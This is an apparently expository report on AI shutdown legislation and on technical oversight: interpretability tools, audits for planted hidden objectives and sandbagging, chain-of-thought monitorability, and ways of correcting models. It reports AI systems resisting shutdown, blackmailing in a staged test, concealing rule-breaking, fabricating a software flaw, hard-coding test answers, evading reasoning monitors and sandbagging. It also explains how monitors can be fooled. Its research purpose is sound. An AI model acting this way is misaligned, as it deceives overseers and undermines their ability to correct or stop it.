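A shutdown can harm people who had nothing to do with the incident. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) recounts that Anthropic could not check nationality on that scale, so the models went offline for everyone. A law that requires proportionate orders will have the same result unless companies build ways to carry out narrower shutdowns beforehand, which is a good reason to make the graduated measures in the House bill compulsory.

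After the same episode, Alan Rozenshtein argued in Lawfare that the government had used export law to shut down the models without any coherent legal framework for when it should do so. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, likewise find it dangerously unclear who would decide, what would go offline, and when a shutdown would be justified. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that officials were far more likely to misuse the power to shut down AI than to use it to stop an emergency.

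Supporters can answer that the June order shows the government already has much of this power, and that a statute would at least set conditions for its use. The House bill requires consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, a report to Congress, and judicial review. But these checks are slow. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary who issued the order to reconsider it, and the Secretary has five days to decide. The order stays in force during that time, and if the Secretary doesn't respond, the request is treated as denied. Companies can also ask a federal appeals court to review the order, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling. California's plan lets developers seek a temporary injunction, which seems a better protection against a mistaken or politically motivated order.

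Thierer also warns of a "false baseline of safety", where companies meet the government's minimum and stop there. A law that only requires a switch to exist carries this risk. Requiring realistic tests, as California's report recommends, would reduce it, because a company would have to show that it can find all copies of an agent and stop them within a stated time.

An opinion article in CyberScoop argues that a compulsory shutdown switch would weaken security. It compares the switch to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US encryption device with built-in government access, in which researchers found a serious flaw a year later. The article acknowledges that the analogy is limited, and the House bill creates no government access that an intruder could take over. But an intruder who gained control of a company's own shutdown function could disable a service that hospitals use. Companies should therefore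 protect that function at least as well as the service, for instance by requiring two people to approve a full shutdown.

### The off-switch game

A law can require a company to keep an off switch, but the agent may still interfere with it. In a statement that Lieu's office published, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute says that advanced models have tried to disable their own oversight in controlled tests. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) examined when an agent would have a reason to let a person decide whether to switch it off.

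In the game, a robot is considering an action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide whether to switch it off. The robot's goal is to benefit the human, but it is unsure how much she would value the action. Suppose that the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Switching off is worth 0, and acting at once is worth

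0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 7 − 6 = 1.

If the human always recognises and stops a bad action, the loss of 6 disappears, and deferring to her is worth 7. The robot therefore does better by leaving the switch alone.

Real people make mistakes. If an overseer blocks good actions and allows bad ones with the same probability e, deferring to her is worth 7(1 − e) − 6e, or 7 − 13e. Acting at once is worth 1, so deferring is better whenever e is below 6/13, or about 46 per cent, which means she only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

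The margin narrows as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good:

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a faultless human | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

Once a robot is 99 per cent confident that its action is right, it has no reason to consult a human who errs one time in twenty. That is reasonable if the robot's confidence is justified, but a wrongly confident robot will overrule her too. Ryan Carey made this objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), which shows that an agent of this kind can ignore a shutdown command if its designers have given it mistaken assumptions about what people value.

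Human reviewers also seldom block good actions at the same rate as they allow bad ones. Suppose a reviewer blocks 14 per cent of bad actions, about the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands. In the original example, this prevents an expected loss of 0.84, which is 14 per cent of 6. If she never blocks a good action, deferring to her is worth 1.84, more than acting at once. If she blocks more than 12 per cent of good actions, or if the delay loses more than 0.84, the robot does better without her. A reviewer who misses most bad actions can therefore still be worth consulting if she is quick and rarely blocks good ones.

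The game supports designing agents to remain uncertain about what people want and to treat people's attempts to stop them as information. It is less informative about present-day language models, because nobody has shown that they choose actions by this calculation.

### Safe interruptibility

An agent can also learn from experience to avoid being switched off. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or earn a larger reward by fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a person switches the robot off and carries it indoors. These interruptions reduce what the robot earns outside, so it may learn to stay inside even on dry days. A different agent might learn to keep away from the person with the switch.

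Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions don't change what it eventually learns to do. It should learn the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it, while still stopping whenever somebody does.

Whether an agent meets this standard depends on its learning rule. Suppose that a robot earns 10 for fetching boxes from outside and 6 for sorting them inside, and that a person interrupts half the trips outside, which then earn nothing. The rule Sarsa estimates the value of going outside from what the robot does next, including the interruptions. The estimate is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the robot stays inside. Another standard rule, Q-learning, uses the best action available next, whatever the robot then does. Its estimate is 10, so the robot keeps going outside. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible, as long as the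 interruptions leave the agent enough opportunity to explore, and that a modified version of Sarsa is too.

The drawback of this method is that an agent which learns nothing from interruptions does not learn that it was doing something wrong. When the clerk stops a forged payment, the company wants the agent to avoid such payments in future. The company has to teach this through a signal separate from the interruption, for example by marking the payment as an error.

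The proofs also cover only what an agent learns from the rewards it gains and loses. A capable model that has never been interrupted might still infer from its task alone that a shutdown would keep it from finishing, and a safe learning rule would not prevent that inference.

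## Inspecting the algorithm inside a trained model

An operator can test whether an agent obeys a stop command by giving one, but the test will miss a problem if the agent would resist only in a situation nobody has tried. Someone would have to find that problem in the model itself. Researchers use interpretability methods to work out which computation inside a model produces its behaviour. These methods could make control more preventive, because a fault is in the model before it does any harm. A provider that found the fault before release could correct it then, instead of relying on a clerk to catch its effects in a payment queue.

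### Written rules and learned weights

The rule against paying unconfirmed accounts takes a few lines of code. A programmer can read them, trace a payment to an account that isn't on the register, and find the faulty line if the software makes the payment anyway.

The code that runs a large language model is fairly short, since it mostly repeats the same operations on long lists of numbers. Reading it reveals almost nothing about how the model will treat, for example, a forged invoice, because that depends on the model's weights. Llama 3.3 70B, an openly published model often used in safety research, has about 70 billion weights, and no single weight contains a rule about invoices.

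Researchers therefore usually study what the weights do to a particular text. The model processes the text in a series of layers. In each layer, units called neurons compute new numbers, called activations, for every token. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them harder to interpret than if each responded to a single concept, such as invoices or urgency. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) write in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that this is likely because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have to share them.

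Two neurons can share the work of representing three concepts. Suppose the activations (1, 0) stand for "invoice", (−0.5, 0.87) for "urgent" and (−0.5, −0.87) for "new bank". The first neuron changes with all three concepts, so its value alone does not identify any of them. Someone who knows the three directions can still tell the concepts apart from both values. Most inspection methods search for such directions among thousands of neurons.

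### Probes

A probe, such as the first stage of Anthropic's weapons filter, looks for one concept that the researcher has chosen in advance. To build one for forged invoices, she runs the model on invoices that she knows to be forged or genuine and records the activations h at one layer. She then fits a list of coefficients w and a constant b so that

p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b))

comes out close to 1 for the forged invoices and close to 0 for the genuine ones. The result is a probability for each new invoice.

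She has to test the probe on invoices it was not fitted to, preferably from another source. If all the forgeries in her first set came with an urgent email, the probe may have learned to detect urgency. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) points out that even an accurate probe may pick up information that the model encodes but does not use. An agent could pay a forged invoice even though its activations contain everything needed to recognise the forgery.

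### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. Researchers give it a large collection of activations, and it learns a dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, called features, from which it can rebuild each set of activations using only a few at a time. During training it minimises

|h − (f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …)|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …),

where each f is the strength of one feature and cannot be negative. The first part penalises inaccurate rebuilding, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance. Given the activations (−1, 1.74) from the two-neuron example, a good autoencoder would find "urgent" at a strength of about 2 and leave the other features at zero.

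A person or another model has to choose a feature's label, such as "urgent", by reading the texts that activate the feature most strongly and guessing what they have in common. The autoencoder can rebuild its input accurately even if that guess is wrong, so researchers also test whether the features help with a practical task.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes on one such task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests, when the requests differed from those used in training. The team found that simple probes were very effective and took little compute, and it gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that autoencoders had seemed promising for finding misleading correlations and poor-quality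 data, but simpler methods gave similar results.

These comparisons are strong evidence against using an autoencoder to detect something a researcher can already name and collect examples of. They are less relevant to searching for a fault nobody has thought of, where a probe can't help because there are no examples to train it on.

### Attribution graphs and interventions

An attribution graph traces how a model's active features led to one word of its output for one prompt, which a list of those features does not show. Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They first trained a more readable "replacement model", which imitates parts of the original using 30 million features. For each prompt, they added correction terms wherever the imitation was inaccurate, calculated how strongly each feature affected the others and the output,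 and removed the connections that contributed little. Finally, they grouped features with related meanings by hand.

In the introductory example, the model completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph showed that the model used two steps rather than only a memorised answer. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also showed a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut as well.

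At this stage the graph is still a hypothesis, because it describes the replacement model. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues changed activations in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for "say a capital". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This provides evidence of cause that a probe cannot, because the researchers changed only the supposed intermediate step and the answer changed as predicted. These changes were temporary tests, but developers can also use such changes to control a model.

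The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms. The graphs treat attention, the part of the model that moves information between words, as fixed, so they cannot explain why the model attended to one word and not another. They also don't explain why a feature stayed inactive, which matters for safety because after an accident people often need to know why a model failed to refuse.

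### Words the model is disposed to say

Gurnee and colleagues developed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a method that takes less work per prompt. It is based on how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the model's final layer, both at that point in the text and later. The researchers averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts to get one matrix, J, for each layer. They multiply a set of activations by J, then convert the result into word scores the same way the model's last step does. This produces a ranked list of words that the activations incline the model to say. Many of these words never appear in the answer.

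In one test, an auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results. The model ignored them without comment in its reply, but the lens showed the words "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model was processing them.

An intervention showed that such words can correspond to causes of behaviour. In a staged scenario, an AI assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and finds material it could use to blackmail him or her. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but in 71 per cent of them it wrote that the situation was a test. When researchers removed the directions for words such as "fictional" and "scenario" from its activations, it wrote this in 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180. It still refused in the other runs, usually on ethical grounds.

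A difference of thirteen runs to none is very unlikely to be due to chance. The result also weakens the evidence from ordinary safety tests, since a model may behave well partly because it recognises that it is being tested. An inspection method that can detect and suppress that recognition therefore improves behavioural testing, even if it never finds a fault directly.

The lens shows only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It also doesn't show how concepts relate, so a list containing "supplier", "fake" and "pay" would not reveal whether the model was about to pay the fake supplier or refuse. Some lists make no sense to the researchers.

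### Searching for planted faults

Researchers test whether inspection can catch a fault before release by planting one and asking others to find it. In Anthropic's 2025 auditing experiment, Marks and colleagues used fictional documents to teach a model that reward models, the automatic graders used in training, have certain biases, such as favoring recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to cater to these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams that did not know about this objective then investigated the model, and three identified the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

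Marks and colleagues wanted to compare black-box access, where an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs, with white-box access to the model's internals. Only one of four teams failed, and they all audited the same model, which is too little evidence to tell how much the difference in access contributed.

Lindsey and colleagues later found clear traces of the objective inside the same model. A feature for the graders' biases was active in all 100 of the short conversations they tried, but in only one when they presented the same questions without the conversation format. Suppressing this and related features cut the probability that the model would add an unrequested verse about its own poem, one of the graders' supposed preferences, from about 48 to 12 per cent. The chocolate habit also used stronger pathways that did not depend on these features, so a developer who looked no further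 than the bias features would have missed much of that fault.

Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to a model with a planted objective and found "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 words on ordinary prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared on any prompt in a comparison model without that objective. But both research groups knew what had been planted. An auditor who didn't know would have seen two suspicious words in a list that also contained "chat", "assistant" and "bot".

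#### A larger test with 56 models

*AuditBench* better shows what happens when the investigator does not know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, in each of 56 models. They trained the models in four ways, two of which made a behaviour much harder to uncover. An AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, submitting ten guesses each time. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

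| Tools available to the investigator | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus changes to activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Conversation, plus a second AI model that generates many varied prompts (best version) | 58.0% |

The most successful tools worked without access to the model's internals. White-box tools, which use those internals, raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to investigate, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on the harder ones, which had been trained more strongly not to confess. The tool meant to increase honesty did the most harm because it often made models confess to faults they did not have, and the investigator then spent time on false leads.

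Some of the failures lay with the investigating agent. One model wrote programs that passed tests because the expected answers were hard-coded. A sparse autoencoder gave the agent a strong hint by finding features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. In another case, the autoencoder raised the number of runs in which the agent found a hidden bias against AI regulation from one out of 16 to eight. A black-box tool raised it to 15.

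Better investigators may learn more from the evidence that inspection already produces, but they may also learn more from ordinary conversation, which could leave the gap between the two kinds of tool in place. The results so far support this sceptical view, although all the main experiments used a single underlying model and one small investigator.

#### False alarms

Every model in *AuditBench* had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark cannot show how often an auditor would wrongly flag a harmless one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested auditors at the UK's AI Security Institute and FAR.AI on five models, three harmless and two that deliberately did badly on some tests. After up to 160 hours of work, the auditors classified one of the five correctly, fewer than the three they would have got right by clearing every model. They missed one of the two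 underperforming models and flagged all three harmless ones.

The team that prepared the models had given some of them odd but harmless habits, such as using double negatives, and these habits triggered the probes. Probes still did better than reading transcripts, and correctly indicated deception in one faulty model. In a second phase, the auditors could also train the models further. This helped them find the faulty model they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five models correctly.

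Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report a much better result for the kind of audit that Anthropic runs before release. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. However, these three had not been trained to hide what they were doing. Together, the two experiments, each involving only a handful of models, suggest that current audits can catch an open fault but are unreliable against a hidden one.

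### Inspection in release decisions

Developers now use these methods before releasing models. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's safety tests, Anthropic reported trying attribution graphs, sparse autoencoders and activation oracles as practical tools in its assessment. Activation oracles are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

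Anthropic also used sparse autoencoders on Claude Mythos Preview. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary, lists some of the resulting features, including "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". *Overview*, by the same author, reports that features for concealment were active when earlier versions of the model broke rules and covered it up. This was useful because a log may not show whether a model broke a rule deliberately or by mistake, and the two call for different repairs.

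According to the summary, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit security flaws, an ability that ordinary tests can measure. Inspection instead helped explain bad behaviour that people had already seen. It would be a stronger preventive control if a provider committed in advance to delay a release when inspection finds a specified sign of trouble.

### Written reasoning as a second window

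Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A person or program can inspect this text without access to the model's activations. If an agent writes "the email says to use the new account, so I will skip the confirmation step", a clerk can understand the sentence, and software can hold the payment before it is sent. Inspecting the chain of thought is more useful on long tasks, because a model that needs many steps is more likely to write some of them down.

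A model's written steps are only useful if they are faithful, meaning that they reflect the computation that led to the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found one faithful case and two unfaithful ones. In the faithful case, Claude 3.5 Haiku computed the square root of 0.64, and the attribution graph showed it working from the square root of 64, as its written steps implied. In one of the unfaithful cases, the problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none.

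In the third case, a user asked for five times that cosine and suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the graph showed that the model got this number by dividing the suggested 4 by 5. When the researchers varied the suggestion, the written reasoning consistently arrived at the suggested answer, whereas in the square-root problem the model kept to the correct value. A manager who says "this invoice is fine, isn't it?" before asking an agent to check it could get the same kind of reasoning. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so the examples prove that unfaithful reasoning happens but not how often.

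#### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

Monitoring can still work when some of a model's reasoning is unfaithful, as long as the text reveals most serious misconduct. OpenAI calls this property monitorability. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's description of it as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about a model's misbehaviour.

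OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, acknowledges that the new flagship model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card on a "substantial decrease" across most output lengths. Astra could sometimes avoid detection in tests that pushed it to do so.

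Models' control over their chains of thought increased quickly. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had reported that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought, and took this as support for monitoring those chains. On a measure of this control cited by Forkast, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.1 per cent and Astra 60.9 per cent. A model that can shape its written reasoning won't necessarily do so to mislead anyone, but monitoring can no longer rely on the model being unable to.

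OpenAI reports that the failures appeared mostly when testers instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that it found no sign of hidden messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning. It also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. That figure is hard to interpret if the flags depended partly on the chain of thought, because a model whose chain of thought revealed less would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better.

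Part of the concern is about Astra's design. It uses a looped transformer, which passes activations through the same layers several times before it writes a word, so it can do more of its work without text. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies may take the technique further until no readable steps remain. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports that Pachocki co-wrote a 2025 paper that called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" means of oversight.

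OpenAI released the model anyway, with monitoring of all external use that involves tools. It also concluded that auditors need methods that examine more than the chain of thought. This makes research on activations more urgent, but activation-based methods are not ready to replace reading the chain of thought.

### Warnings during operation

Inspection can sometimes give a warning before a harmful action. During an internal test of Claude Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a flaw in some software and decided to insert a fabricated one. The J-lens showed "fake" as the model wrote "add", before its text contained any sign of deception. For the paying agent, a signal this early would come while the agent was still preparing the transfer, leaving more time to intervene than a signal from the bank's queue.

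Anthropic's weapons filter already uses activations in this way. The J-lens needs only one matrix multiplication per layer, so a provider could apply it to large numbers of conversations too.

The harder problem is deciding which signals to act on. "Fake" appeared in the model's activations when Opus 4.6 fabricated a flaw, but also when Opus 4.5 correctly recognised fabricated search results. An agent that spots a forged invoice should also have "fake" somewhere in its activations, so software that froze every payment on that word would stop the agent when it was working well. A provider would have to combine the word with other evidence, such as whether the agent is about to pay, and measure how often the software misses harm or stops the agent wrongly, as with any other filter.

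Using a monitor's results in training can also make them less reliable. If developers reward a model for producing no suspicious words, it may learn to behave better, or it may only learn to keep those words out of view. Developers can partly guard against this by keeping at least one inspection method out of training and using it only for checking.

An operator that rents a model without access to its activations has to rely on the provider to run these checks and pass on any warning before the payment goes out. Monitoring the model's written reasoning requires less access, but the operator still needs the full text.

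### Showing that a fault is absent

The most valuable result would be proof that a model contains no dangerous fault. The methods described so far cannot provide such proof, although reading a short program sometimes can. Lindsey and colleagues write that there is "a very significant likelihood" that their methods would miss a computation important for safety. They think a search that finds nothing should lower the estimated danger only modestly.

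How modestly depends on the chance that the audit would have found a fault that was there. Suppose people think, before the audit, that a model has a 10 per cent chance of containing a serious hidden fault, and that the audit never accuses a sound model. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that remains is

0.1 × m/(0.1 × m + 0.9),

where m is the share of faults that the audit misses.

| Faults the audit detects | Chance of a fault after a clean result |
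|---|---|
| 22% | 8.0% |
| 58% | 4.5% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

The first two rows use rates from *AuditBench*. The first is the average over all tools for the hardest type of model, and the second is the average over all models for the best tool. Even the better rate leaves almost half the original doubt. Repeating the audit helps only if a second attempt can find what the first one missed. Two independent audits that each detect 58 per cent would reduce the chance to about 1.9 per cent. But Sheshadri and colleagues found that some types of training made a model hard to investigate with nearly every tool, so if one audit of such a model fails, repeated audits will tend to fail too.

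Planted faults may also be easier to find than accidental ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that planting a behaviour through narrow training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, while a fault that develops over months of ordinary training could be spread more widely. Gurnee and colleagues warn that well-practised behaviour can occur without the activations their lens reads, so an unwanted behaviour might become harder to detect as it becomes ingrained.

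The results of an inspection also depend on the inputs the inspector chooses. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Later safety training made it behave well in ordinary conversation, but it still misbehaved when programming. On ordinary programming requests, the lens showed words such as "trick" and "secretly" even when the visible answer looked normal. On other subjects, it showed no such words. An inspector who tested only conversation would have found no sign of misbehavior in either the model's answers or the lens output.

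Detection rates could rise. Current tools can trace a model's computation for only a quarter of prompts, but five more years of the same progress might give auditors tools that trace most of it, and developers could choose designs that are easier to inspect. Models are changing too, however, and Astra shows that a new design can remove one way of inspecting a model before researchers have found another. A provider that finds no fault today therefore has reason to continue testing and to keep the €10,000 cap, which limits the loss whether or not the fault exists.

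## Changing the algorithm under human control

When an audit or an accident reveals a fault in a model, somebody has to correct it without creating another. Suppose the company discovers that its payment agent skips the phone call to the supplier whenever an email describes the payment as urgent. Until the company or the provider fixes the agent and checks that the fix works, the company depends on the limits and approvals around the agent to prevent harm.

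### Ways to correct a model

The least invasive correction is to give the model a new instruction. Activation steering adjusts the numbers a model computes while it runs. Editing changes selected weights directly, and unlearning tries to remove some knowledge or ability. Fine-tuning trains the existing model further, and retraining builds a new one. The company or the provider can also return to an earlier version. The times below are rough and exclude testing, which often takes longer than the change itself.

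| Correction | Who can make it | Time to make it | What it affects | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New instruction | Operator or provider | Minutes | Tasks that use the instruction, if the model follows it | Repeat the failed case and similar ones |
| Activation steering | Whoever runs the weights | Hours or days to find a direction, then immediate | Every answer while it is switched on | Compare answers with and without it |
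| Weight edit | Whoever holds the weights | Minutes | One fact, and possibly others | Ask about the fact, its consequences and unrelated facts |
| Unlearning | Whoever holds the weights | Hours or days | One subject and its neighbours | Try to bring the knowledge back |
| Fine-tuning | Provider, and some operators | About an hour for a small run | Possibly all behaviour | Test well beyond the corrected task |
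| Retraining | Provider | Months | Everything | Repeat every test |
| Earlier version | Provider, or an operator who can still get it | Minutes to days | Everything | Confirm which version is running |

Some providers will fine-tune a copy of a model for an operator that rents it. An operator that runs published weights on its own machines can do everything in the table except retrain the model, which costs too much for most companies.

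### Instructions and activation steering

The company could add "always telephone the supplier, however urgent the email" to the paying agent's instructions. It could then run a hundred urgent test invoices with the old and new instructions and compare how often the agent skips the call. If the new instructions cause trouble, the company can restore the old ones in a minute.

Steering uses the directions that interpretability researchers find in a model's activations. A simple way to get one is to average the activations h over examples of careful behaviour, do the same for careless behaviour, and subtract:

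d = average h (careful) − average h (careless).

While the model runs, software replaces h at one layer with h + αd, where α sets the strength. Setting α to zero restores the original model exactly, so steering is easy to reverse.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with other methods of making a model work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers. It used 500 concepts and two versions of Google's Gemma 2 model, with 2 billion and 9 billion weights. Another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

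| Method | 2-billion model | 9-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| Fine-tuning a small adjustment to the activations (LoReFT) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Steering with a trained direction (ReFT-r1) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Steering with a difference of averages | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Steering with a sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

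The instruction's lead was much larger on the bigger model. Stronger steering also made every steered model worse at following the user's instruction.

Part of the autoencoders' poor result came from badly labelled features. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose features by matching them with the tags people gave to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Steering with those features scored close to LoRA but below prompting. Their procedure also discarded features that seemed unlikely to steer well, so the result applies only to the best features, not to every concept a developer might need. They add that comparing steering with prompting can seem unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions.

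*AxBench* tested whether a method can add a topic to an answer, but a safety correction usually has to remove a behaviour. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a test closer to that. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of harmful answers to unrelated questions from zero to 40.7 per cent. They then steered it towards honesty using a direction from the original model, which lowered the rate to 24.2 per cent with one version of the method and 20.8 per cent with another. On a separate honesty test, the steered model scored higher than the original model. A provider that checked only the honesty score would have concluded that the model was repaired, although it still gave harmful answers to about a fifth of the unrelated questions.

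### Editing and unlearning

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced a method called ROME, which changes a single fact inside a model. They treated one layer's weights as a table W that turns a key k, the activations for a subject such as the Eiffel Tower, into a value v, which leads the model to say "Paris". To make the model say "Rome" instead, an editor needs new weights that turn the same key k* into a new value v*. The simplest such change is

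W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)k*ᵀ/(k*ᵀk*).

Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*. The added term is rank-one, meaning it is the product of one column of numbers and one row. A key at right angles to k* gives the same value as before. But if k* is (1, 0) and another subject's key is (0.6, 0.8), the edit shifts that subject's value by 60 per cent of the intended change. ROME reduces such disturbance by accounting for which keys are common in ordinary text.

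*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran et al., 2024) found that edited models often failed to adjust facts that depend on the edited one. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also place it in Italy. *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024) found that a long series of edits made a model gradually lose other knowledge and then abruptly ruined it. A supplier's account number therefore belongs in a register that the agent looks up, where a clerk can change it and know that nothing else has changed.

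Editing out a general tendency is harder than editing a fact. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) tried three kinds of weight edit on a model that had become broadly harmful through fine-tuning, and none removed the tendency. Blocking the relevant directions in the activations throughout fine-tuning prevented it, reducing harmful answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, but also stopped the model from learning the task it was being fine-tuned for. These results come from one model with 14 billion weights, so other models may respond differently.

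Unlearning usually means further training that makes a model worse on texts about the unwanted subject while keeping its performance on everything else. A developer might use it to remove knowledge of how to make a dangerous virus. If the model then fails an exam on the subject, it may have lost the knowledge or only stopped expressing it. Łucki, Wei and colleagues found in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples could bring back most of the supposedly removed ability. A provider should therefore try to restore the knowledge before claiming to have removed it, especially before publishing the weights, because anyone can try to restore it after that.

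### Broad effects of narrow changes

Fine-tuning is quick enough to use as an emergency repair. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), a run took roughly 20 to 75 minutes on a single high-end chip. However, the effects of fine-tuning are hard to confine to the behaviour that needs correcting.

Betley and colleagues showed this in a 2025 experiment, which *Nature* published in January 2026. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), they fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 programming tasks with answers that contained security flaws. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave harmful answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model gave none. Asked for its philosophical thoughts, for instance, the fine-tuned model suggested that AI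 should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

The rate depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf notes that the 20 per cent comes from eight questions the researchers had selected, and that the rate was 6 per cent on 48 questions they had registered in advance. The lower figure better indicates how the model would answer a question that wasn't chosen to produce a striking result. Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Toulouse Business School, in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* (2026), points out that more capable models reached about 50 per cent. The rate also rose when a question had the same format as the training examples. This matters because companies' software often puts users' questions into fixed templates.

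#### Controls and later experiments

Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on the same flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure examples for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause it, and the apparent intention behind the code seems to matter.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) extended the experiment to bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on each set of bad advice caused broad misalignment, but fine-tuning it on correct advice did not. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had the same effect on another model as the bad advice. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), a replication, found misalignment rates of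 about 17 to 35 per cent across several models and subjects.

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues compared sparse autoencoder features before and after fine-tuning. A feature that responds to speech by morally dubious characters had become more active. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced harmful answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced them. They suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training texts, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with their other habits.

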